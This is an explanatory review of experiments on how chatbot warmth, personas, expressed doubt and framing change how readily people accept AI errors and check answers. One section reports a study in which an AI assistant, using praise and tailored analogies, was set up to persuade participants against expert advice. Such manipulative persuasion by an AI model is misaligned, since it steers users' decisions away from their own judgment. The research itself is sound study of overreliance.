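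When the AI was wrong, 67% of participants who saw plain answers gave the same wrong answer, compared with 35% of those who had no AI. In the first-person group, the figure was 56% when the AI's answer contained no doubt and 48% when it did. In the impersonal group, the figures were 67% and 52% respectively. Doubt reduced deference to errors, but participants still gave the wrong answer more often than those who had no AI. This analysis was exploratory, so it carries less weight than the preregistered results.

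Participants did not rate the tool as more human-like when it expressed doubt in the first person. The doubt therefore probably affected their answers through the information it conveyed, rather than by making the tool seem like a person.

### How a random warning can help

Kim and colleagues inserted the doubt at random, regardless of whether the answer was correct, so participants couldn't use it to tell which answers were wrong. The first-person group still became more accurate.

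The most likely explanation is that doubt gave participants a reason to check the answer, and by checking they could find out whether it was right. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that did not. One wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google." However, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly overall in their use of sources.

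Participants in the first-person group may also have become warier of answers that expressed no doubt. When such answers were wrong, these participants were correct 44% of the time, compared with 33% for participants who saw only plain answers. By a rough calculation, d′, which measures how well people tell correct answers from false ones, was about 0.8 in the plain group. It was about 1.3 in the first-person group, both for answers that expressed doubt and for those that didn't. This fits people checking answers more often, since general suspicion would have made them reject more correct answers too.

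### The same words with and without information

Suppose that Maya, the "finance colleague" from the invoice example, gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and opens 17 with "I'm not sure, but". If eight of those 17 are wrong, an answer with the warning has a 47% chance of being wrong, compared with about 2% for an answer without it. The clerk can then spend ten minutes with the contract when an answer is most likely to be wrong. If Maya's warnings fall at random, an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong with or without one. The warning sounds equally human in both cases, but it helps the clerk choose which answers to check only if it appears more often on wrong answers.

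A name, a voice or a friendly tone usually doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, because it accompanies right and wrong answers alike. Expressions of confidence at least seem to, and people respond to them strongly. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people relied on an AI's answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time when it began with "I'm completely sure it's".

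The pronoun seems to have made no difference. "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" also scored 4%, and "With high certainty it's" also scored 92%. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the gap between doubtful and confident phrases is far too large to be noise.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) directly tested whether warnings need to be accurate. Its 210 UK participants judged recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. The person could not see the pieces, and the AI, GPT-4.1, chose the wrong one about 64% of the time. With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of its wrong moves and 79% of its correct ones, so they could not tell the two apart.

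Adding an exact description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong moves to 57% and left acceptance of correct moves unchanged. The researchers then added expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while acceptance of correct moves fell only slightly, to 74%.

The researchers used the right answers to decide where to put these warnings, which no real product could do. They also tried a realistic version, which put the same warnings wherever the model's own estimates showed high uncertainty. Participants thought the AI seemed about equally unsure in both versions, but with the realistic warnings they accepted 50% of wrong moves and only 60% of correct ones. They were no better at telling correct moves from wrong ones than participants who saw the description with no warning, and may have been worse.

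The realistic warnings were hardly better than random. Of the moves they flagged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% if moves had been flagged at random. Random warnings did help in the medical experiment, but participants there could search the web, whereas those in the puzzle experiment had only the AI's messages to go on. An inaccurate warning can still help if it sends people to a better source, but if they have none, it mostly makes them reject good answers.

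The medical experiment is from 2023, when chatbots made more mistakes and many people had little experience with them. The 2026 results confirm that people accept fewer errors when a chatbot expresses doubt, but only if the warnings mark actual errors or are easy to follow up. Newer models still don't reliably express doubt where they are wrong. In separate tests on the puzzle task, Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 asked for clarification after only 6% of instructions, and that its uncertainty was a weak guide to its errors. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites similar evidence that a model's expressed doubt does not reliably match how certain it is.

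More detail about uncertainty can also backfire. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments increased agreement with the AI. Marking it on the relations between pieces of information led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

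Sources let people check an answer without relying on the AI's self-assessment. In an experiment with 308 participants, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. A link to the payment clause would probably help the clerk more than any change to how Maya talks.

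## Friendly chatbots that give wrong answers

A friendly tone could change how often people check a chatbot's answers or how readily they agree with them. Pak and colleagues found that students accepted fewer false answers from a polite chatbot, though some of its phrasing may have sounded unsure. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested an enthusiastic chatbot and let participants use the web while a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

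### One wrong answer in two styles

The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but many web pages credit Asian elephants, which passed the test in a better-known 2006 study. The chatbot's answer appeared on the same page as the question, so everyone saw it. The chatbot gave each participant three correct answers and three wrong ones, randomly assigned to the questions.

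The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which first wrote a neutral answer with links to sources. The warm version then rewrote that answer in its own style, so the substance stayed the same.

| Part of the answer | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | No greeting | "Amazing question!" |
| Claim, when wrong | Asian elephants were first | The same claim, with emotional words and emojis |
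| Closing | No friendly sign-off | An offer to explore the topic further: "I'd be happy to dive in with you!" |

Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.7 and the neutral one 4.8 on a seven-point warmth scale. Both scores are above the midpoint, so the experiment compares a very friendly chatbot with a fairly friendly one. The added warmth was also superficial, consisting of praise, enthusiasm and emojis. Neither version used a model trained to be warm, and such training can make answers less accurate.

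### Agreement rose, but accuracy did not clearly fall

When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. The paper reports an effect of 0.72 in log-odds, which means the odds of agreeing (the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of not agreeing) roughly doubled. Someone who would agree with the neutral chatbot half the time (odds of 1) would agree with the warm one about two-thirds of the time (odds of 2). The average increase across participants would be smaller, perhaps ten percentage points by a rough calculation from the published variances, because many participants would almost certainly have agreed, or disagreed, with either version.

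The table below converts the effects of warmth into odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Odds ratio (95% range) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 2.1 (1.1 to 3.9) | .030 |
| Agreed with a correct answer | 0.66 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.8) | .057 |
| Chose the right option when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.3) | .347 |
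| Opened a non-AI website | −0.59 | 0.6 (0.1 to 3.1) | .502 |
| Opened another AI source | 0.24 | 1.3 (0.3 to 5.7) | .751 |

The estimated effect of warmth was almost the same for wrong and correct answers. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but p-values of .030 for wrong answers and .057 for correct ones are no evidence that the effects differ. The simplest reading is that warmth made people more willing to accept any answer, like the persona in the middle row of the invented table of 100 answers.

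The four answer options may explain how people could agree with more wrong answers without becoming less accurate. Suppose that each chatbot gives 100 people the wrong answer, elephants. With the neutral chatbot, 45 people choose elephants, 30 choose dolphins, which is the right answer, and 25 choose one of the other two animals. With the warm one, 55 choose elephants, 29 choose dolphins and 16 choose another animal. Ten more people accept the chatbot's error, but only one fewer has the right answer, because the other nine would have been wrong anyway. In the real data, a substantial loss of accuracy is also possible, since the estimate is negative and its range is wide.

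The doubling of the odds also depends on which other variables the statistical model adjusts for. The model compares participants who reported the same confidence, familiarity with the topic and trust in chatbots, who thought the question equally difficult for the chatbot, and who opened the same number of pages. All of these were measured after participants had seen the chatbot's answer. If the friendly tone changed any of them, adjusting for them could make its effect look larger or smaller than it was. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups without these adjustments would avoid this problem.

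Warmth has a significant effect in only one of the paper's nine models that include it (p = .030). The researchers predicted that warmth would increase agreement, which counts in the result's favour, but this p-value is still weak evidence after that many tests.

Participants also had to explain how they decided whether to trust the chatbot. Only seven mentioned its tone, and four of them saw it as a negative. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Warmth may work subconsciously, as Yazan and colleagues conclude, but people would also say little about the tone if it had hardly affected them.

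### Some people always check and others never do

In this experiment, checking the chatbot's answers was mostly a habit that people already had. Browsing records show that 82 of the 199 participants opened at least one non-AI website on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Only 54 did so on some questions but not others, as most participants would have done if they had checked only the answers that looked doubtful. Participants were also no more likely to open such a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

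Only 33 participants said they always check answers, while 115 said it depends, often on whether an answer sounds wrong, and 51 did not mention checking. So at least 49 of the 82 who opened a website on every question did not say they always check.

Because people's checking habits differed so much, the experiment could not measure the effect of warmth on checking precisely. Very roughly, the effect of the warm chatbot on checking with non-AI websites could be anywhere from a decrease of 15 percentage points to an increase of 8. Finding no change is therefore weak evidence that warmth does not affect checking.

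Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of who checked the answers. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. They also agreed with it more, whether it was right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues call this prior trust, but they measured it after the task. Someone who had looked up six answers and found three of them wrong had good reason to give chatbots a low rating, so low trust may have been partly or entirely a result of checking.

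The difficulty ratings have the same problem. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with its answer. But they gave this rating after choosing their own answer, so some may have rated the question as too hard because they had already concluded that the chatbot was wrong.

An earlier survey by the same team, *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025), also linked trust, frequent use and human-likeness. It compared 113 Americans who used both Google and ChatGPT daily with 60 who used only Google daily. On five-point scales, the first group rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy (4.3 against 3.5) and more human-like (4.0 against 3.0). They were also more willing to prefer it for being human-like "despite incorrect or misleading information" (3.5 against 2.7). But they were just as willing to accept errors in exchange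 for ease of use, so human-likeness may have no special effect. The survey also measured only attitudes and didn't test whether people believed false answers.

### When checking does not help

Participants in the 2026 experiment who opened more non-AI websites did not tend to give better answers, partly because the researchers looked for topics on which sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity after Brazil. The intended answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page listed Venezuela as having more. A participant who opened that page to check the chatbot's wrong answer would have found it confirmed.

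The clerk with the invoice is in a better position because the contract settles the matter. An experiment where the web is full of misleading information can't show how much checking helps when there is one authoritative document.

The chatbot also supplied links, but these made up only about 1% of the non-AI pages participants opened. People who wanted to check mostly ran their own searches.

Participants who consulted other AI tools gave more correct answers, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using a second AI to verify the first. Their more detailed analysis weakens the case for this advice. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate than people who used fewer, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used more AI sources. People who consult several AI tools may simply be better at this kind of task.

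Participants who rated their knowledge of AI terms such as "hallucination" and "token" more highly also tended to give better answers when the chatbot was wrong, although they did no more checking than others. Participants who said they were familiar with a topic, however, agreed with more of the chatbot's wrong answers, perhaps because those answers were common misconceptions.

These participants probably checked more than most people do. Many potential recruits dropped out when they learned they had to install a browser extension, and every question page had a "Web Search" button. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, which may have excluded some of the most deferential users. On a typical question, about 55% of participants opened a non-AI website, while in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, only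 19% of those who saw plain answers reported searching the internet.

### A friendly assistant that argues with experts

The same researchers later separated warmth from personal context, meaning explanations that refer to the user's background. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 UK adults whether they would approve a budget that experts recommended for StormShield, a flood-barrier system in a fictional city. The budget would set aside money for the project's risks, leaving less for other public services. Participants also rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

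Participants then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It ran on GPT-5.4 and used the same counterarguments with everyone. In its warm form, it praised the participant's questions and added emojis. In its personal form, it explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Afterwards, participants made the decision again.

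| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | People who first approved the budget and then rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal context | 11.5 points | 60% (41 of 68) |
| Neutral, personal context | 4.4 points | 54% (39 of 72) |
| Warm, no personal context | 4.0 points | 58% (42 of 73) |
| Warm, personal context | 8.2 points | 56% (44 of 78) |

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Without personal context, warmth made the assistant 7.7 points less persuasive after adjustment for participants' characteristics (95% range 1.1 to 14.3). With personal context, warmth seemed to make it 4.0 points more persuasive, but that difference could easily be due to chance. On average across both situations, warmth reduced persuasion by 1.9 points, which could also be due to chance.

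Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. They did not test either explanation. They also suggest that personal references suited a warm assistant's style but clashed with a neutral one's, which might explain why combining warmth with personal references did better than either alone.

Decisions hardly differed between the warm and neutral assistants. With the groups combined, 57.0% of initial approvers switched after talking to the warm one and 57.1% after talking to the neutral one. The 95% range for that difference is about 11 percentage points either way, so even this larger experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and it doesn't contradict the earlier estimate that warmth raised agreement with wrong answers by around ten points.

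Of the two experiments' questions, only the mirror question has a correct answer, so participants who chose elephants had accepted an error. Participants who rejected the StormShield budget deferred to the AI but did not necessarily make a mistake. Participants also had no independent sources on the fictional city and nothing to lose from a bad decision.

The high switching rate also doesn't isolate trust in AI over experts. Every participant talked to an assistant, so no comparison group just reconsidered the decision or read the same arguments in a leaflet. Participants also heard from the assistant last, and it was instructed to end each answer by encouraging them to re-evaluate the budget. Some people probably changed their minds because they had heard the other side.

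In the first experiment, people who said they knew more AI terms did better when the chatbot was wrong. In the second, people who rated their AI knowledge higher were more likely to follow the assistant, even though they rated it less honest and more biased. A company therefore can't assume that staff who feel knowledgeable about AI will resist its advice.

### Two personas for a health search

*The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) studied a health-search agent with either a friendly or a scientific persona. The 57 participants clicked through a prewritten conversation about coffee and heart health. The friendly agent used emojis and humour, and said that filtered coffee is less likely to "mess up your cholesterol levels". The scientific agent called filtered coffee "less atherogenic", meaning less likely to clog arteries.

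The agent gave three replies, one of which was wrong. Each reply linked to two pages with accurate information, one imitating a scientific journal and the other a popular website. Participants then answered a true-or-false question about each reply and earned a small bonus for correct answers.

Degachi and colleagues expected the scientific persona to seem more authoritative, so that participants would check less and agree more. They detected no difference between the personas in agreement, accuracy or trust. Participants rated both agents' competence above the neutral point, although both agents had made a mistake.

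The sample was too small to make these null results informative. Each of the 57 participants saw only one wrong reply. If about half of people accept such errors, an experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the personas only if that difference is at least about 37 percentage points. The larger study of the enthusiastic chatbot suggests an effect of around 10 points.

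Participants' answers were also an imperfect measure of belief. One participant accepted a wrong dose limit from the agent but reached the correct answer by accident, reasoning that a dose below the limit was close enough to it to be risky. Others read a correct reply and drew a false conclusion from it.

Degachi and colleagues report a positive result on checking, which is that people loaded the source pages more often with the friendly persona. The persona did not significantly change how many different links they opened. But 38 of the 57 participants opened no links, while four loaded source pages more than 20 times each. A few people switching back and forth between tabs can produce such a result by themselves.

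The statistics are also doubtful. The model has 18 coefficients for 57 people, and the one for the persona is −71. Taken literally, this means that the scientific persona reduced page loads by a factor of about 10³¹ in the model's baseline group. A coefficient this extreme usually means that a model has too many terms for its data. The model also assumes that the variance of page loads roughly equals their average once the other variables are taken into account. The variance was about 16 times the average, so the reported p-value of .007 is probably much too small.

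The same doubts apply to the finding that the effect depended on health literacy, the ability to find and use health information. That analysis splits participants into groups of 17, 18 and 22, then splits each group again by persona. Degachi and colleagues warn that the sample may be too small to generalise from, at least for trust.

Some participants wrote that they opened links only when they wanted to read more about a topic. Others wanted everything in one place and saw no reason to leave the chat. One was satisfied with the agent partly because it gave sources, but admitted to not checking them. A link can make an answer more believable to users like this, even if they never check it.

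### What prompts people to check

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments relevant to AI advisers that organisations offer as their own, such as a bank's chatbot or an employer's assistant. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. People who use such systems are usually trying to finish a task, and research on ordinary conversation suggests that they seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them.

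Blanchard and colleagues describe two things that might prompt a user to check a chatbot's answer. The user may notice something that looks wrong, such as a contradiction or an implausible number, or may know that a type of content, such as policy terms, medical advice or citations, is risky however good the answer looks. Users often don't notice anything wrong because false answers can be as fluent as true ones, which may be why participants in the mirror experiment checked right and wrong answers equally often. Knowing that the content is risky could prompt a check even when an error is convincing, but no study in the review compared risky topics with less risky ones.

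General warnings have done little. According to the review, Kıyak and colleagues found that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. Spearing and colleagues lowered people's general trust in AI, but specific false claims from an AI influenced them as much as before. Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer and two other interventions with 400 participants. Each reduced overreliance in some cases, but they generally did not help people use good advice and reject bad advice.

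Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, and this helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. A company could similarly show the clerk "Check payment terms against the contract" beside any answer about a due date.

Degachi and colleagues propose an agent whose persona changes with the system's confidence, from warm and informal when confidence is high to colder and more scientific when it is low. Users would have to learn what the change of tone means, so a written warning would be easier to understand. The system would also have to detect when it is likely to be wrong. The proposal relies on the finding that people with low health literacy clicked more links with the scientific persona, which is one of the least certain results in the paper.

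A company can also weaken its own warnings. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer usually advertises the same system as reliable, which encourages users to treat its answers as already checked. A friendly persona might strengthen this effect, but none of the 18 studies in their table tested the same warning with and without a friendly persona.

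## A chatbot called Alex: tests of human-like design in six countries

The experiments on friendly chatbots had at most a few hundred participants each, too few to rule out moderate effects. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 2,400 people in six countries one of several versions of a chatbot, some more human-like than others. They asked participants how human it seemed and let them entrust it with points worth real money. The most human-like version was called Alex, or a local equivalent outside the English-speaking sample.

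### What people notice in a chatbot

The researchers first ran a study in 2024 to find out what makes a chatbot seem human. In it, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes, on everyday topics such as food preferences. The researchers told the chatbot not to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions. Participants then rated it on ten traits and described in their own words what had made it feel human or not.

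About 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness in their own descriptions. They wrote instead about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%), how fast it replied (23%) and whether it seemed authentic (18%). Many people apparently rate a chatbot as conscious without having thought much about it during the chat.

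The percentages for the descriptions are rough. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the two human coders who provided the benchmark often disagreed. Their average kappa was only 0.28, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Still, coding errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for consciousness.

Ratings also varied by country. On a scale from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely human-like), participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave the chatbot an average of 3.98. Those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea gave it 3.29. The researchers formed these two groups after seeing the data, and part of the gap may exist because people in different countries use rating scales differently.

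### Four versions of one chatbot

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 400 people in each of Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They varied two sets of cues independently, which gave four versions of the chatbot with about 600 users each.

One set of features, called design characteristics, covered the chatbot's appearance and delivery. The human-like version had a personal name, a human emoji as its picture, and replies that used slang and emojis and varied in length and speed. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and quick, uniform, neutral replies. The other set, conversational sociability, covered how the chatbot treated the user. A sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while an unsociable one kept to facts and the task. The researchers told all participants they were talking to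 an AI.

| Design | Sociability | Change in human-likeness rating (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like | Low | Baseline |
| Human-like | Low | +0.20 (0.07 to 0.34) |
| Machine-like | High | +0.18 (0.05 to 0.32) |
| Human-like | High | +0.39 (0.25 to 0.52) |

The two effects add together. The full persona raised the rating by 0.386 points on the five-point scale, a modest change of about a third of a standard deviation. This is a little over half the gap between the two groups of countries in the first study. The plain version was already good at conversation because it ran on the same model, so the experiment compares a fairly human-like chatbot with a somewhat more human-like one.

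According to the paper's abstract, the persona made the chatbot seem more human in all six countries. But the country-by-country results show a statistically significant rise only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. In Egypt, India and Japan, the change could be due to chance.

### Would you give Alex your money?

After the chat, participants played a version of the trust game, which the economists Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. Each participant started with 100 points, worth a cash bonus at a rate they knew in advance, and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI then decided how many of the tripled points to return. The game had one round.

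Suppose a participant with 100 points sends 50, and the AI receives 150. If the AI returns 75, the participant finishes with 125. If it returns nothing, the participant finishes with 50. A participant therefore gains by sending points only if the AI returns more than a third of what it receives, and one who expects it to keep everything should send nothing.

The amount sent measures trust in roughly Ibrahim and colleagues' sense of a willingness to be vulnerable. It has an advantage over a questionnaire because people lose money if they misplace their trust. The amount also depends on how much a person likes to gamble, but random assignment should balance this across the four versions.

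People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like chatbot as to the least human-like one (p = .97). The sample was large enough to suggest that any difference was small. The 90% interval for the difference, calculated from the published test, extends about a tenth of a standard deviation either way. If the standard deviation were 30 points, for example, that would be about 3 points out of 100.

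The researchers also asked participants how much they trusted the AI, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they trusted it more than other humans. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either. The question about correct information is the closest the experiment came to measuring whether people defer to an AI's errors.

People did write more to the most human-like chatbot. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues attribute this exploratory finding to the chatbot's wordiness, since people wrote longer replies when it said more. A company that counts longer chats as a sign of trust could misread this effect.

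### Opposite results in Brazil and Japan

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that the average conceals opposite reactions in different countries. In Brazil, human-like design made participants report more trust in the AI, more willingness to use it again and more readiness to see it as a friend. In Japan, it reduced all three.

In Japan, however, trust fell with only one version of the chatbot, which combined human-like design (a human name, slang and emojis) with low sociability (a factual manner). Japanese participants may have disliked that mismatch. Yazan and colleagues suggested a similar clash in their flood-barrier assistant. Even the full persona did not clearly make the chatbot seem more human in Japan, so it is hard to attribute the lower trust to anthropomorphism.

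All the country comparisons were exploratory. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. The persona's effect on human-likeness in the full sample was smaller than that. A difference between two countries' effects would have to be about 0.56 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

Six self-report questions, six countries and three comparisons with the plain chatbot also allow 108 tests, of which about five would be significant by chance alone. Chance could also explain why several answers moved together in Brazil. Someone who says they trust a chatbot will probably also say they would use it again, so if one group happened to contain more enthusiasts, all of its scores would rise.

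The researchers wrote an analysis plan before collecting the data but never formally registered it because of an upload problem. They say they followed the plan and labelled any departures as exploratory. The missing registration matters little for the trust game, where the one obvious comparison showed no effect, but it matters more for the country results, because the researchers had many comparisons to choose from. A new trial in Brazil and Japan, with several hundred people for each version and a registered prediction, could settle whether the difference is real.

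### Did Alex seem more competent?

People found the chatbot more human when it had a persona, but they trusted it no more. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that the persona raised ratings on seven of the ten traits, but not on competence, intelligence or consciousness. They draw on a theory that people have good reason to trust an AI when it is capable and its aims match theirs. On this account, Alex's name and warm manner did not increase trust because they gave people little evidence of its abilities or aims.

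The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a persona that did suggest expertise might work differently. But the experiment did not test it, since no version of the chatbot seemed more competent than the others. Perceived competence may also have had little room to rise, since 90% of participants in the first study rated a chatbot with no such persona as intelligent.

None of the ten traits concerned whether the AI shared the user's goals, and participants read in the trust game's instructions that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points. A friendly manner is unlikely to suggest good intentions to someone who has just read that. Participants might have sent Alex more money without the warning.

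A better test would give the same chatbot a title such as "nutritionist" and see whether perceived competence and trust rise together. Existing evidence on titles gives the theory little support. ALEX-3's place in the hierarchy made no clear difference on average, though that experiment measured checking rather than trust.

Participants who saw the chatbot as more human did trust it more, but the researchers note that this is only a correlation.

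### Small talk contains few errors to catch

The researchers chose harmless everyday topics for ethical reasons and to keep the conversations comparable across countries. If a chatbot says it loves mangoes, there is nothing to verify. The researchers also planted no errors and gave participants no task in which a false statement could lead to a bad decision. The trial therefore measured what people thought of a pleasant conversation partner and whether they would risk points on it. It did not test how people decide whether a particular statement is true, as a clerk handling an invoice must.

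A chatbot's design may affect errors even when a study finds no effect on trust, as happened with Pak and colleagues' polite chatbot. Alex could have changed how many false claims people accepted, in either direction, without changing the amount they sent.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recognise most of these limits. They warn that the results may not apply to medical or financial advice, voice assistants or relationships that develop over months. Their sample was also unusually attentive, because they excluded 1,212 people, most of whom had failed an attention check, leaving 2,400 participants. People who skim a survey may also skim a chatbot's answers.

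The researchers conclude that human-like design is not risky in itself and that rules should take account of culture and context. Three of the four work at Google, which sells chatbots, and the fourth did the research while there. They state that the company had no role in the study. The trial supports their conclusion for trust in casual conversation, but it offers no evidence on whether a persona is safe where errors matter.

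*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measured whether people reached correct answers when advised by several AIs at once. Making the advisers more human-like, with features such as pictures, names and a conversational tone, did not reliably change participants' overall accuracy. Individuals differed in how far they went along with the group to fit in. The researchers suggest that advisers presented as experts, or as members of the participant's own group, might exert more pressure.

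### Liked more, obeyed less

The two theories about Maya predict opposite effects on trust, and the trust game found neither. Experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) favour the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are more objective than people. The psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni completed her dissertation, *Challenging the Benefit of Anthropomorphism on Human-AI Collaboration with AI Voice Agents*, at the Georgia Tech Sonification Lab in 2025. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four of her experiments and reports that people liked human-like agents more but more often did what robotic ones said.

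In one experiment, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Participants who rated the agent as more human-like changed their answers less. In the six-country trial, by contrast, people who saw the chatbot as more human trusted it more. Both findings are correlations, so they don't show what effect a persona has.

In another experiment, a voice agent advised participants on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. Participants again preferred the human-like agent but followed the robotic one's advice more. This is better evidence about the two kinds of agent, but such questions have no agreed answer, so following the advice was not necessarily a mistake.

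Scott-Sharoni also had participants play the prisoner's dilemma against an AI. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Participants became less cooperative over time with a human-like agent, but their behaviour toward a robotic one stayed steady. She had predicted that people would retaliate when a human-like agent didn't cooperate. People may similarly hold an error against an assistant with a human persona for longer than against one without, but a selfish move in a game is quite different from a false statement.

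The last and most realistic of the four experiments used a driving simulator, and participants did not consistently obey either agent. The preference for robotic advice may therefore be weaker in practice than the trivia and moral questions suggest. The university's article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers cannot judge how large or certain the differences were.

Georgia Tech concludes that robotic agents are better "when safety and compliance are the point". That is good advice for a guide-dog robot stopping its owner from stepping into traffic, but compliance is less desirable when the agent is wrong. By reducing compliance, a human persona might protect the clerk from Maya's mistake but also make her correct answers less useful. The university's article does not report compliance separately for correct and false advice.

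### Companion, tool or machine?

Companies can also make AI seem human through how they describe it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this using three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, one as tools and described useful tasks, and one as potential companions with intentions of their own. Another group watched no video.

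In a first study of 470 US adults, the companion video made people rate language models as more human-like (2.6 on a seven-point scale, against 2.2 in the other groups) and credit them with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. But people who had watched it trusted the models' outputs less than those who had watched the tool video (4.3 against 4.8).

A second study, with 604 new participants in August 2025, measured reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with two options each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Each question came with a prewritten answer from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have banned diving there. The researchers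 varied the two faults independently, so a self-contradicting answer could still reach the right conclusion.

| Video | Participants' answers that matched Theta's |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The differences are well within chance (p = .487). By a rough calculation, the gap between any two groups has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so an effect as large as the enthusiastic chatbot's estimated ten points would probably have shown up. The companion video changed people's beliefs about language models, but there is no sign that it made them accept more answers.

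The machine video did make people less likely to agree with self-contradicting answers. Those who had watched it agreed with 57% of them, compared with roughly 64% in the other groups. They were no more suspicious of consistent answers, agreeing with 87%, so the video seems to have made them more alert to contradictions. The researchers had preregistered this comparison, which makes it more credible than the country results for Alex.

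In this experiment, people could not tell whether an answer was true just by noticing that it contradicted itself, because half of the self-contradicting answers were correct. Noticing contradictions would help more with a real system if its self-contradicting answers were usually wrong. But many false answers, like Maya's confident "30 days", contain no contradiction.

Chen and colleagues varied what people heard about language models in general but kept Theta the same for every group, with no portrait or friendly manner. Their result therefore concerns advertising and public information more directly than personas. Using Theta may have undone some of the videos' effect. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who answered the questions before rating language models' cognitive abilities gave somewhat lower ratings than those who had not yet seen Theta's answers (5.4 against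 5.8 out of 7). The evidence for this difference is weak (p = .042), but it would make sense, since they had just read four self-contradictory answers.

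## When a warm persona makes the model itself less accurate

In the experiments with Theta and the enthusiastic chatbot, every group got answers with the same substance, so any difference had to come from how people reacted. But training a model to be friendly may also change what it tells people. A persona can therefore increase the number of false claims people accept by making them accept a larger share of the AI's errors or by making the AI produce more errors.

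A warm persona's effect on the model's accuracy multiplies with its effect on how often people accept wrong answers. If clerks ask an assistant 1,000 questions, it gets 10% of them wrong, and they accept half of those wrong answers, they end up accepting 50 wrong answers.

| Invented assistant | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 50% | 50 |
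| Warm, and people accept more | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Warm, and the model errs more | 130 | 50% | 65 |
| Warm, with both effects | 130 | 60% | 78 |

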